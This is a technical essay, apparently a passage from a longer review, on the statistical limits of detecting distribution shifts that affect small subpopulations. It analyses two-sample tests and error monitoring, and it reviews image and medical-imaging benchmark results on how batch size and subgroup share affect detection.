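Batches this large also require a lot of computation. The standard estimate compares every input with every other, and two samples of 120,000 contain about 29 billion pairs. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used at most 1,000 inputs for their MMD tests. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* proposes splitting the data into chunks and comparing only matching chunks. Splitting 5,000 inputs into 50 chunks of 100 cuts the number of comparisons about fiftyfold, and in simulations this gave more power for the same computing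 time. The MMD version had more power with larger chunks, so using smaller chunks to save computation loses some power.

### Classifier tests

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label the reference inputs 0 and the batch inputs 1, shuffle them together and split them into a training set and a held-out set. They train the classifier on the training set and measure its accuracy on the held-out set. If P and Q are the same, the inputs don't help predict the labels, so the accuracy should be close to 50%.

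When only 1% of inputs have changed, even a perfect classifier does hardly any better than that. It can place affected inputs correctly every time if A and B do not overlap, but the other 99% look the same in both samples and it gets half of them right. Its accuracy is 0.99 × 50% + 0.01 × 100% = 50.5%. In general, twice the best possible accuracy equals one plus the total variation distance between P and Q, an identity that *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) states for its own version of the test. That distance is π × TV(A, B), so

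best accuracy = 1/2 + π × TV(A, B)/2.

With m held-out inputs, the accuracy varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√m. For 80% power, the excess over 50% must be 2.8 times that standard deviation (1.96 for the false-alarm rate plus 0.84 for the power). An excess of half a percentage point, which corresponds to a share of 1%, therefore needs about 78,000 held-out inputs. A share of 10% needs about 780, and a share of 0.1% needs about 7.8 million. Lopez-Paz and Oquab use a one-sided test, which counts only accuracies above 50% as evidence and lowers the 78,000 to 62,000.

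Training the classifier also takes data, so if half of each sample goes to training, the reference sample and the batch must each contain 78,000 inputs. The calculation assumes that the classifier learns the best possible rule, which is optimistic because 99% of its training examples have uninformative labels.

Using accuracy as the test statistic takes more inputs than necessary, because it requires the classifier to guess on all the ordinary inputs, and those guesses account for nearly all the random variation. *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (Kübler, Stimper et al., 2022) recommends comparing the average of the classifier's continuous scores in the two samples instead. Rounding the same classifier's scores to yes or no lowered its average detection rate on a set of image shifts from 61% to 51% at 500 inputs.

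The gain can be much larger for rare but obvious shifts. A classifier that has learned to recognise black images can give all the others the same score, so they add no noise. By the same approximation, fewer than 1,000 held-out inputs from each sample are then enough at a share of 1%, so n is again of order 1/π. But the classifier first has to learn to recognise the affected inputs from the ten or so in a training set of that size, which is easy for black images but may be impossible for a subtle change in texture. If the affected inputs look just like a large part of the normal ones, the continuous scores don't help.

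### Average error, when labels are available

Some operators learn the correct answers and can monitor the model's error rate directly. This catches changes that no test on inputs can detect, but the error rate is averaged over all inputs, so a change in a rare subpopulation has little effect on it.

Suppose that a model is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs and on 10% of a subpopulation with a share of 1%. After a shift, it is wrong on 50% of the subpopulation and still on 5% of the rest. The overall error rate goes from

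0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 10% = 5.05%

to

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50% = 5.45%.

The rise is 0.4 percentage points. To detect a difference between two error rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, each sample needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

labelled inputs, where 7.85 is the square of 2.8. In this case n is about 49,000. Such a batch contains about 490 members of the group, and the model makes some 195 more mistakes on them than before. Those mistakes are hard to notice among roughly 2,460 that were there anyway, since the difference between two such totals varies by about 70 by chance.

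An operator who can identify the group and test it alone needs far fewer labels. With error rates of 10% and 50%, the same formula gives 17 members of the group in each sample, which is the average number in a batch of 1,700 inputs. The normal approximation is poor for such small numbers. An exact test needs roughly two dozen members, or fewer than 2,500 inputs, compared with 49,000 when the group is not tested separately. The operator labels only the group's members, so the number of labels falls even more than the number of inputs.

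Evaluations with ordinary amounts of labelled data would miss this shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of prediction models for tables of data, classifies a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, the smallest drop that its conservative bound can distinguish from chance with 1,280 labelled inputs. If the model in the example got every member of the group wrong, its overall error would rise by only 0.9 points, so this rule would classify the shift as benign.

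In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another. They point out that such a small overall drop can hide a harmful one in a subgroup. For example, if the whole two-point drop fell on 5% of patients, accuracy for those patients would be 40 points lower.

The table lists the batch sizes. The first three rows are for the most detectable change that a group of the given size can undergo, and the last two use the error rates from the example.

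| Test | Share of 10% | Share of 1% | Share of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, one score | 370 | 37,000 | 3.7 million |
| MMD, threshold valid for any distribution | 1,200 | 120,000 | 12 million |
| Classifier accuracy, held-out inputs | 780 | 78,000 | 7.8 million |
| Average error, labelled inputs | 680 | 49,000 | 4.7 million |
| Error within the group alone | 170 | 1,700 | 17,000 |

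The table's rows use different criteria, so they can't be used to rank the tests. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov and MMD rows give the number of inputs at which the true difference reaches the alarm threshold, while the others give the number needed for 80% power. The MMD threshold is also unusually conservative. But the number of inputs grows roughly with 1/π² in the first four rows and only with 1/π in the last.

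### Whether large services have enough data anyway

An online service with ten million inputs a day can fill these batches quickly, collecting 37,000 in about five minutes and 3.7 million in nine hours. So for a share of 1%, the sample size is no obstacle to such a service, provided the affected inputs change as drastically as assumed in the table.

Rarer groups also matter at large services. A group with a 0.01% share still accounts for 1,000 inputs a day at this service. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need 370 million inputs, or 37 days of traffic, to detect even a complete displacement of that group. For a group that makes up one in 100,000 inputs, it would need ten years of traffic.

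The rarer the group, the more of its members the model mishandles before the test can be expected to detect the shift. A batch of 3.7/π² inputs contains 3.7/π affected ones, which is 37 when the group's share π is 10%, 370 at 1% and 37,000 at 0.01%.

Labels also accumulate more slowly than inputs, because somebody has to check each answer or wait for the outcome, and in medicine that may take years. The 115,973 women in the retrospective study by Kelly and colleagues would fill just over two batches of 49,000.

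A test may also use only a small part of the available data. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, tested several methods on a table with 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online marketplace. The exact MMD test required too much computation for the full table, so they ran it on 3,000 rows at a time, and they limited the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to 20,000 rows. With two samples of 20,000 and a correction for the 11 columns in their benchmark, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold corresponds to a complete displacement of about 1.7% of the rows. The test will usually miss rarer changes, however many rows the table has.

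Pullu and colleagues also ran two methods that can process all the rows. One approximates MMD with a few hundred random features per row, so its computation grows only in proportion to the number of rows. They artificially altered a known fraction of the rows, and when the changes were strong, this method detected 80% of the shifted segments with 3% false alarms. When they altered only 0.29% to 0.57% of the rows, neither method could reliably tell shifted segments from normal ones, even with more than a hundred million rows available. They leave open whether the tests were too insensitive or the alarm thresholds were badly set.

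The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test failed for a different reason. Some columns behaved like identification numbers, with different values in the reference sample and in later segments. The test therefore raised an alarm on every segment, including those Pullu and colleagues had not altered.

### The floor set by benign variation

Identification numbers are an extreme example of benign variation. Most real differences between batches are smaller, but a large enough batch will make them significant too. If harmless weekday effects move the curve of one score by one percentage point, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test starts to detect them at about 37,000 inputs. It starts to detect a complete change in 1% of the inputs at the same batch size, and the statistic may be the same in both cases.

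Rabanser and colleagues got a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ even for the harmless slant of the MNIST sixes. They also split photographs of objects by viewing angle, putting angles from one half of the circle in the reference sample and the other half in the batch. The test detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before. In a dataset of census data on income, one of the 14 in *When to Trust a PFN*, the inputs shifted substantially but the model's accuracy went up.

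The labelled example can show how benign variation limits detection. Suppose the overall error rate differs from the reference by a random amount each week, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, because some weeks bring more difficult cases. A standard test allows only for sampling noise. The second column below shows how often it raises an alarm in a normal week. The third shows its power to detect the rise of 0.4 points if the operator has raised the threshold enough to bring false alarms back to 5%.

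| Labelled inputs in each sample | False-alarm rate, standard threshold | Power, corrected threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 15% |
| 49,000 | 41% | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 84% | 26% |
| unlimited | 100% | 27% |

The corrected test detects the shift less than a quarter of the time with 49,000 inputs, the number that gave 80% power without benign variation. Even with unlimited data, it detects the shift only 27% of the time, because a larger batch averages out the sampling noise within a week but not the differences between weeks.

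For 80% power with unlimited data, the overall error has to rise by 2.8 × 0.3, or 0.84 percentage points. If the group's own error rises by 40 points, its share must be at least 2.1%. More generally, if benign variation moves the overall statistic with a standard deviation of τ, and the shift moves the group's own average by Δ, the smallest share that the test can reliably detect is about

π = 2.8 × τ/Δ.

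The batch size n does not appear in this formula, so below that share a larger batch does not help.

An operator who knows that Mondays differ from Sundays can lower the floor by comparing Mondays with Mondays, which reduces τ. Averaging over time also works if the remaining variation is independent from week to week and the reference sample spans many weeks. In the example, about five weeks of large batches would reveal the rise with 80% power. Power then depends on the number of weeks, and the shift has to last that long. Averaging is much less useful against slow changes such as seasons or an ageing population, because successive weeks then deviate in the same direction.

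Testing the group alone avoids most of the problem, because Δ is no longer multiplied by π. If the group's error rate normally varies by three percentage points from week to week, a rise of 40 points is about 13 times the normal variation.

Several methods try to ignore harmless shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should depend on whether a shift damages the model's performance, and that merely testing for any shift is impractical. The method in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) raises an alarm when the model's average error over time exceeds its original level by more than a tolerance the operator chooses. It therefore ignores shifts like the one in the photographs, which leave performance unchanged. But if the tolerance applies to the average over all inputs, a tolerance above 0.4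 points would also make the method miss the group whose error rate rose from 10% to 50%.

Singh and colleagues apply the tolerance within subgroups instead. An expert chooses the smallest subgroup to consider and the smallest loss of performance that matters within it, partly so that staff don't get frequent alarms about negligible changes. With a minimum share of 1% and a tolerance of five points, the group in the example would easily meet both thresholds. The method still has to find that group among all the other possible subgroups, and searching through them reduces statistical power.

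## Experiments that alter a chosen share of the images

Researchers can check the last section's arithmetic by altering a known share of a dataset and counting how often a test detects the change. Rabanser and colleagues did this on a large scale, and several later studies reuse their design.

The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each dataset, 10,000 normal images served as the reference and another 10,000 represented deployment inputs. The experiments altered 10%, 50% or 100% of the second set and drew batches of 10 to 10,000 images from it, or up to 1,000 for MMD. The false-alarm rate was set at 5%, and every setting was repeated with five random splits of the data.

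They also compared ways of reducing an image to a few numbers, including two linear projections, the codes of a trained and an untrained autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it), and the ten output scores of a classifier trained on normal images. Applying a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the classifier's scores, with a Bonferroni correction, worked best. Over all settings, this method detected the change in 47% of runs with 100 images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The same test on raw pixels detected it in 36%, 54% and 72% of runs, and a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart detected it in 21%, 51% and 67%.

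For the best method, the detection rates by share and batch size were:

| Share altered | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 15% | 24% | 25% | 28% | 44% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 14% | 28% | 52% | 53% | 60% | 68% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 26% | 41% | 61% | 64% | 70% | 82% | 84% | 86% |

When at least half of the images were altered, 50 images were enough to detect the change in over half of the runs. When 10% were altered, detecting the change that often required 1,000 images. The best MMD test did no better at 10%, detecting the change in 26% of runs with 100 images and 44% with 1,000.

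### What the detection rates average over

Each rate above pools 100 runs, covering ten kinds of change, two datasets and five splits. The rates therefore aren't power curves, which show how often a test detects one particular shift as the batch grows. A rate of 54% could mean that the test detects every change about half of the time, or that it always detects half of the changes and never the others. The rates below, separated by kind of change, show that the second is closer to the truth. Each pools 30 runs, ten for each share.

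| Change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% |
| Small rotation, displacement and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Medium rotation, displacement and zoom | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| Large rotation, displacement and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Adversarial changes (tiny edits that mislead the classifier) | 43% | 83% | 90% |
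| Removal of images from one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Medium transformation of half the images, plus removal from one class | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Images from one class only, some of them transformed | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows make the 10% results look better than they are. In the first, Rabanser and colleagues always transformed half of the images and varied only how many images of one class they removed. In the second, they always used images from only one class and varied only how many of them they transformed. A test with a nominal share of 10% could therefore also include a change to half of the images or to the whole mix of classes.

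At 100 images, the test detected all 30 runs of the one-class change and 28 of the 30 runs that transformed half of the images. These two changes therefore supplied at least 18 of the 25 detections at a share of 10%. That leaves at most seven detections in the other 80 runs, or about 9%, which is not much better than random alarms at 5%. The same subtraction gives roughly 43% at 1,000 images and 58% at 10,000. If every image is altered, it gives about 56%, 80% and 83%. (The published rates are rounded and don't reconcile perfectly, so these figures may be off by a few points.)

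Five splits are also too few to estimate the power for any single setting, because a test with 70% power would detect the shift in all five about one time in six.

### Removing images from one class

The removal experiment is the study's only pure prevalence shift. The affected class makes up about 10% of the images, so removing a tenth of it removes only 1% of the dataset and lowers the class's share from 10% to 9.1%. Removing half of the class lowers its share to 5.3%, and removing all of it lowers the share to zero.

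According to the formula for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, detecting a change of Δ in a class's share takes about 6/Δ² images. This assumes ten scores, a Bonferroni correction, and a classifier that separates that class almost perfectly from the rest.

| Part of the class removed | Change in its share | Predicted batch size |
|---|---|---|
| all | 10 points | 600 |
| half | 4.7 points | 2,700 |
| a tenth | 0.9 points | 72,000 |

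The test should therefore detect none of the three removals with 100 images, one with 1,000 and two with 10,000, for overall detection rates of about 0%, 33% and 67%. The observed rates were 7%, 40% and 70%. The prediction assumes equal sample sizes. Comparing every batch with all 10,000 reference images would roughly halve the first two batch sizes needed for detection but would not change the predicted pattern. Detecting the removal of a tenth of the class would still take more than the 10,000 images in the largest batch.

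### Does the required batch grow with 1/π²?

If the number of images needed grows with the inverse square of the altered share, a share of 50% should take four times as many images as a share of 100%, and a share of 10% should take a hundred times as many. In the table of detection rates by share, the test reached 66% with 10,000 images at a share of 10%, and 64% with 100 images at a share of 100%, a factor of about 100. The factor is smaller at lower detection rates. At a share of 10%, for example, the test reached 54% with 1,000 images, which corresponds to between 20 and 50 fully altered images, a factor of 20 to 50. The two combined changes explain part of this difference, because they are easy to detect in small batches whatever the nominal share.

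Pullu and colleagues reran the benchmark before turning to their marketplace data, and their average detection rates for three of the tests came within 3 to 5 percentage points of the original ones. They also report median p-values for each kind of change and each share of altered images, which allows a cleaner comparison. The table gives the smallest batch at which the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on raw pixels had a median p-value below 5%. The predictions scale up the result for fully altered batches, allowing for the gaps between the batch sizes tested.

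| Share altered | Noise: observed | Noise: predicted | Transformations: observed | Transformations: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | – | 200 | – |
| 50% | 200 | 80–200 | 500 | 400–800 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2,000–5,000 | none | 10,000–20,000 |

The observations fit the 1/π² rule about as well as such widely spaced batch sizes allow. The experiments used no batch size between 1,000 and 10,000, so a test that needs 2,000 to 5,000 images first succeeds at 10,000. The medians also pool two datasets and three strengths of each change, so they aren't power curves for a single shift.

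In the rerun, 50 images were enough to detect the combined changes easily at a nominal share of 10%. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to the images and the class mix shifting together. If they kept the original design, a simpler explanation is that far more than 10% of the batch had changed.

### Why outlier detection might suit the 10% case

Rabanser and colleagues suggested outlier detection for shifts that alter only 10% of the images, because their tests did much worse on these than on shifts that alter 50% or 100%. An outlier detector scores each image separately, so the unaltered 90% don't lower the score of a badly distorted image.

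*Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) has a simulation that supports looking at extreme values. It draws 100 scores from a normal distribution and raises about 5% of them by up to ten standard deviations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did badly, while higher criticism and the paper's own test, which also looks for a few extreme scores, did better. Shifting 5% of the scores changes the true cumulative distribution by at most 0.05, well below the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's alarm threshold of about 0.14 for 100 scores and a known reference distribution.

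Of the changes in the image benchmark, strong noise is the most obvious candidate for this approach. The approach would probably help little with faint noise, and not at all with the removal of images from one class, which is a prevalence shift.

Rabanser and colleagues try to identify altered images with the classifier that tells the two samples apart. They rank the images by how confidently this classifier assigns them to the new batch, ask a person to label the top ones, and check whether the monitored model gets them wrong. This could be a good way to find a small affected group with few labels. But they use the ranking only once the classifier's accuracy is significantly above 50%. When 1% of the images are altered, reaching that threshold takes about 78,000 held-out images, even with a perfect classifier.

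### Better tests at the same shares

Kübler and colleagues repeated the benchmark with their own classifier test, in which software spends up to five minutes selecting and tuning a model to separate the two samples.

| Share altered | Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | classifier scores, Rabanser and colleagues | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 10% | automatically tuned model on raw pixels | 24% | 52% | 68% |
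| 100% | classifier scores, Rabanser and colleagues | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| 100% | automatically tuned model on raw pixels | 62% | 78% | 100% |

When all 10,000 images were altered, the new test detected every change, including the faint noise that barely affects a classifier's output scores. When only 10% were altered, it did no better than the older method. A two-point difference is not meaningful with so few runs, and the combined changes also inflate these rates. A better model can help when the representation hides the change, but it can't make up for having too few altered images to learn from.

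Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2024), in *MAGDiff*, got much larger gains by using the monitored network's internal signals. For each image, they record the signals that pass through the connections of one layer and measure how far this pattern is from the average pattern for each of the ten classes. This gives ten numbers per image, and they run a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number. The idea is that these signals keep information about the image that the final output scores discard.

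In a later study, researchers added noise, blur or geometric changes to 25%, 50% or 100% of the images in five datasets and tested batches of 10 to 1,000 images. Unlike the earlier benchmark, this study gives proper power estimates for single shifts. Each estimate uses 1,500 pairs of samples, so the margin of error is at most about 2.5 percentage points.

These are some of their results for MNIST with half of the images altered. Levels run from I, the weakest, to VI.

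| Change | Representation | 50 images | 100 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, level II | output scores | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| Noise, level II | internal signals | 11% | 29% | 56% | 99.9% |
| Noise, level IV | output scores | 4% | 18% | 58% | 100% |
| Noise, level IV | internal signals | 61% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Blur, level IV | output scores | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 45% |
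| Blur, level IV | internal signals | 30% | 63% | 94% | 100% |

For noise at level IV, the internal signals gave about the same power with 50 images as the output scores did with 200. For the fainter noise, the internal signals had more power with 50 images than the output scores had with 1,000. Power can fall well below 5% here because the Bonferroni correction pushes the test's false alarm rate below its nominal rate.

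By the 1/π² rule, reducing the share of altered images from 50% to 1% multiplies the required batch by 2,500, which far outweighs the twentyfold saving. The internal signals reach 93% power with 100 images when half are altered, so they would need 250,000 images to reach the same power at 1%. This is an extrapolation, since Arnal and colleagues tested no share below 25%.

They also averaged power over all datasets, changes, strengths and shares. At 100 images, the average was 41% for internal signals and 25% for output scores. They warn that only the comparison between the two methods is meaningful, because the averages pool very different settings, including strengths deliberately chosen to range from nearly undetectable to obvious. The same caution applies to the rates in the original benchmark.

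Greater sensitivity also has a drawback, because some of the changes detected would be benign variation in deployment. On MNIST, the internal signals reliably revealed blur that hardly affected the model's accuracy. The method brought no improvement when only the mix of classes changed.

### Few experiments go below 10%

Recent work on two-sample tests tends not to vary the share of altered images. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) compares normal CIFAR-10 images with blurred, swirled or noisy ones and varies the severity of the corruption. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (2025) compares whole collections, such as the CIFAR-10 test set and a newer set built to resemble it, and varies the sample size. These experiments are useful for ranking tests, but they don't show how the tests perform when nearly all inputs are unchanged.

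An exception comes from research on scientific discovery. *AutoSciDACT* (Bright-Thonney, Reissel and colleagues, 2025) looks for small amounts of something new in large datasets. It first trains a network on labelled examples of known classes to reduce each input to four numbers, so that members of the same class end up close together. It then trains a second model to tell a new batch from a much larger reference sample. The test statistic measures how much better the second model's learned distribution fits the batch than the reference distribution does. The paper calibrates this statistic by running the test on 500 batches that contain nothing new.

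In the image experiment, the network trained on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the batch included images of the tenth, which is a new-group shift. Similar experiments used simulated particle collisions, gravitational-wave recordings and tissue images. Across these experiments, the test reached a significance of three standard deviations (a p-value of about 0.001) when the added examples made up as little as 1% of the batch.

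This fits the theory, because a new class can occupy a region with few normal inputs. In a batch of 10,000, a 1% share is 100 inputs. If 1,100 normal inputs usually fall in the same region, their count has a standard deviation of about 33, so 100 extra inputs raise the count by three standard deviations. The new class can therefore share a region with about a tenth of the normal inputs and still be detectable, if the model finds that region.

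The conditions were favourable, though, because Bright-Thonney and colleagues assumed that the reference sample exactly matched the normal part of the batch. They left differences in recording conditions to future work, but an operator would have to separate the new 1% from benign variation. Their network also learns to place members of a class close together, so it may suppress a subtle change inside a known class, such as the effect of a software upgrade on otherwise normal images.

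The marketplace experiment by Pullu and colleagues also includes shares below 10%, but it uses a table instead of images. They changed an artificial yes-or-no label and left the other columns alone. Their tests failed in the weak scenarios, where at most about 1.4% of the labels in any segment changed. In the strong scenarios, up to 26% changed.

Lack of data doesn't seem to explain the failure. At full strength, the weak change moves the proportion of "yes" labels by about 0.6 percentage points, while sampling noise in the 100,000 reference rows is about 0.13 points. Counting the labels in that one column could have revealed the change if the proportion was otherwise stable from segment to segment. The general tests had to detect it among 11 columns that also varied naturally.

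None of these experiments changes the appearance of 1% of the images while keeping the mix of classes the same. Upgrading five of 498 X-ray machines would have this effect.

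## Experiments that change the mix of patients in medical images

Medical researchers have mostly studied prevalence shifts, where only the mix of patients changes. In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (2024), Koch, Baumgartner and Berens simulated such shifts with 130,486 retinal images from 31,805 patients in California.

They first trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness, from 0 (healthy) to 4. Grades of 2 and above count as referable. The model caught 66% of the referable cases overall, but this sensitivity ranged from 50% for Native American patients to 79% for Indian patients. A clinic that mostly sees one group could therefore get much worse results than the average.

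The 50% sensitivity for Native American patients is an uncertain estimate. The test set has only 261 images from these patients, and if 14% of those images show referable disease, as in the whole test set, the estimate is based on about 37 images. The true sensitivity could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. Koch and colleagues also say that the model isn't fit for clinical use. They built it to show why a change in the mix of patients could matter.

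They then compared three tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate:

- The classifier test compares the trained network's average scores in the two samples instead of using its accuracy.
- The deep-kernel test is an MMD test whose measure of similarity is itself a neural network, trained to make the two samples look as different as possible.
- The third is the method that worked best for Rabanser and colleagues, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the grading model's output scores.

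The reference sample contained images of adequate, good and excellent quality. For each simulated shift, the deployment batch contained only images of adequate quality, only images from patients with other eye diseases (co-morbidities), only images from women, or only images from one ethnic group. In a further experiment, the batch contained only images too poor to interpret, which were absent from the reference sample.

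With 500 training images and 500 test images from each distribution, the classifier test detected the quality and co-morbidity shifts every time. Unusable images were easier to detect. After training on 100 images, the classifier test needed about 50 test images and the deep-kernel test needed about 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also needed about 50, and it requires no training images from deployment.

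The shift to women only was much harder to detect. Human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal image. The classifier test reached 79% power with 500 test images, but only after training on 30,000 images, and the other two tests failed to detect the shift. An operator who had the patients' sex on file would need only about 16 images in each sample, because the share of men drops from 40% to zero.

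Koch and colleagues had trained the same kind of detector on all the available training images in their 2023 version of the study. Comparing the two versions shows how much the classifier test's power depends on training data.

| Batch contains only | Deployment images for training | Power, 50 test images | Power, 100 test images | Power, 500 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adequate-quality images | 1,000 | 47% | 81% | 100% |
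| adequate-quality images | about 32,000 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| patients with co-morbidities | 1,000 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| patients with co-morbidities | about 7,800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| women | 1,000 | 4% | 8% | 4% |
| women | about 47,000 | 58% | 78% | 100% |

With 1,000 training images, the test for the sex shift does no better than random alarms at any of these batch sizes. The classifier hasn't learned what distinguishes the two samples, so more test images don't help.

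### A shift towards a rare group and a shift within one

In these simulations, every image in the batch came from the subgroup. Shifts towards a rare group are therefore the easiest to detect, as the results for ethnic groups show. The last column gives the number of training images with which the classifier test detected the shift perfectly or nearly perfectly on 500 test images.

| Group | Normal share | Change in share when the batch contains only this group | Training images |
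|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 69% | 31 points | 2,000 |
| White | 11% | 89 points | 100 |
| African descent | 8% | 92 points | 500 |
| Asian | 6% | 94 points | 500 |
| Native American | 0.9% | 99 points | not tested |

Koch and colleagues suggest that a shift towards an underrepresented group resembles the arrival of unfamiliar images. A simpler explanation is that a prevalence shift is easier to detect when the group's share of patients changes more, and a rare group's share has more room to increase. A batch made up entirely of Native American patients, one of the two smallest groups in the dataset, would probably have been easy to recognise too.

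If Native American patients keep their 0.9% share but a new camera changes the appearance of their images, the difference is π(B − A), with π equal to 0.009, and a batch of 500 contains four or five altered images. If the camera changes these images by as much as they already differed from other patients' images, the overall difference is about 113 times smaller than in the all-Native-American batch. By the 1/π² rule, a test that needed 100 images to detect the prevalence shift would need more than a million to detect this one. If the altered images look like nothing in the reference sample, about 1,000 images might be enough.

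Overall sensitivity would dilute such a change just as average error does. If the model's sensitivity in this group fell from 50% to zero, overall sensitivity would fall by about 0.4 percentage points. Detecting that drop with 80% power takes roughly 180,000 diseased images in each sample, or about 1.3 million images at the dataset's rate of disease. Testing only within the group takes 12 diseased images in each sample, which a stream of about 9,600 images supplies.

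So the high detection rates for small ethnic groups are very weak evidence that shift detection would protect patients in those groups at an ordinary mixed clinic. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists detecting gradual degradation within patient subgroups from limited data as an open problem.

Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) simulated a case closer to this problem in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*. They took a model's predictions for breast cancer patients from four sources, treated each source as a separate hospital, and replaced stretches of the predictions with random values. A single monitor for the pooled predictions detected 55% of the drifted batches, while separate monitors, each with a reference sample from its own hospital, detected 86% on average.

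Dilution probably explains much of the gap, but the separate monitors also raised more false alarms, in 14% of normal batches compared with 7%. When each hospital's monitor used the pooled reference sample instead, false alarms rose to 35%, presumably because the hospitals already differed from one another. Separate monitoring can also leave too little data for each hospital. Two of the four had only 11 and 14 reference cases. Even the smallest hospital supplied 6% of the test cases, so none was as rare as a 1% subpopulation.

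### Over-representing low-quality images

In one experiment, Koch and colleagues varied the strength of the shift. They over-represented low-quality images by a factor of 5, 10 or 100 instead of filling the batch with them. Detection rates rose with the factor, and the classifier test detected the weaker shifts better than the other two tests did. In the 2023 version, it detected even the fivefold shift reliably.

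Images of only adequate quality already make up 40% of this dataset, and a factor of 5 raises their share to 77% if it acts as a weight in the random draw. In their 2022 study, Koch and colleagues applied the same factors to handwritten fives and to tissue images from one hospital. The table shows how much the result depends on a group's normal share.

| Group | Normal share | Factor 5 | Factor 10 | Factor 100 |
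|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate-quality retinal images | 40% | 77% | 87% | 99% |
| Fives among handwritten digits | 9% | 33% | 49% | 91% |
| Native American patients (not tested) | 0.9% | 4% | 8% | 47% |

The weakest shift in the retinal experiment therefore changes the mix by 37 percentage points. Applying the same factor to Native American patients would change it by 3.4 points, and detecting that change would take roughly 120 times as many images if the two groups were equally distinctive. The experiment shows that a mixed batch can trigger the test, but its shifts are much larger than those a rare group produces.

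### The images needed to train the detector

With the training images included, the quality shift took 1,000 deployment images instead of 500, and the sex shift took 30,500 for 79% power.

Detection sometimes still works with fewer training images. When Koch and colleagues cut the training data to 1% in the 2023 version, the classifier test still detected the quality shift 72% of the time with 100 test images, while the detection rate fell to 14% for the deep-kernel test and 3% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. But in these experiments, every deployment image used for training came from the affected group. If only Native American patients' images had changed, a training set of 500 would contain four or five changed images, and collecting 500 changed images would require about 57,000 in total.

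Roschewitz and colleagues rejected classifier tests for continuous monitoring because each new batch requires a new classifier. Instead, they summarised images with networks trained in advance without diagnostic labels, and ran an MMD test on the summaries. One network was trained only on ordinary photographs and still worked well on medical images, so no network has to be trained on deployment data.

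Tests on these summaries detected changes in the proportion of chest X-rays that came from women 85% of the time on average with 250 images, and every time with 1,000. A test on the diagnostic model's outputs detected fewer than 5% of these changes. With 250 mammography exams, the output test detected 25% of changes in the mix of machines, while tests on most of the summaries detected at least 80%. The output test was better at detecting a change in how common the disease was, so Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running both kinds of test.

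They conclude that 500 test images are enough to detect and identify shifts with more than 80% accuracy. That holds for the shifts they simulated, which were large. Even one of the milder ones lowered the share of women from 44% to 25%. Sex was also far easier to detect here than in the retinal study, presumably because it affects the anatomy visible in a chest X-ray.

### Smaller changes in the mix, and a real one

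Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues tested smaller changes in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024). They drew batches of 4,000 from 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a hospital group in Ontario and replaced between 5% and 50% of each batch with images from one kind of patient. An MMD test that combined image summaries with the diagnostic model's outputs detected a 5% replacement with patients aged 18 to 35. It detected replacements with patients over 65, or with inpatients, only when they reached 30%.

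Kore and colleagues say the reason for this difference is unclear. Part of it comes from how common each group already is. Young adults normally make up 6% of the patients, so replacing 5% of the batch with young adults raises their share by 4.7 percentage points. Patients over 65 already make up 62%, so replacing 30% of the batch with them raises their share by only 11.4 points. The rest probably depends on how distinctive the images are, since the test detected added inpatients (normally 57%) more easily than added outpatients (19%), even though the same replacement changes the mix less for inpatients.

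The test detected a change of 4.7 points, which is small compared with those in the retinal study. By the inverse-square rule, detecting a one-point change in the share of young adults would take about 88,000 images. At the average rate of the full dataset, which covers five years, collecting that many would take a little under two years.

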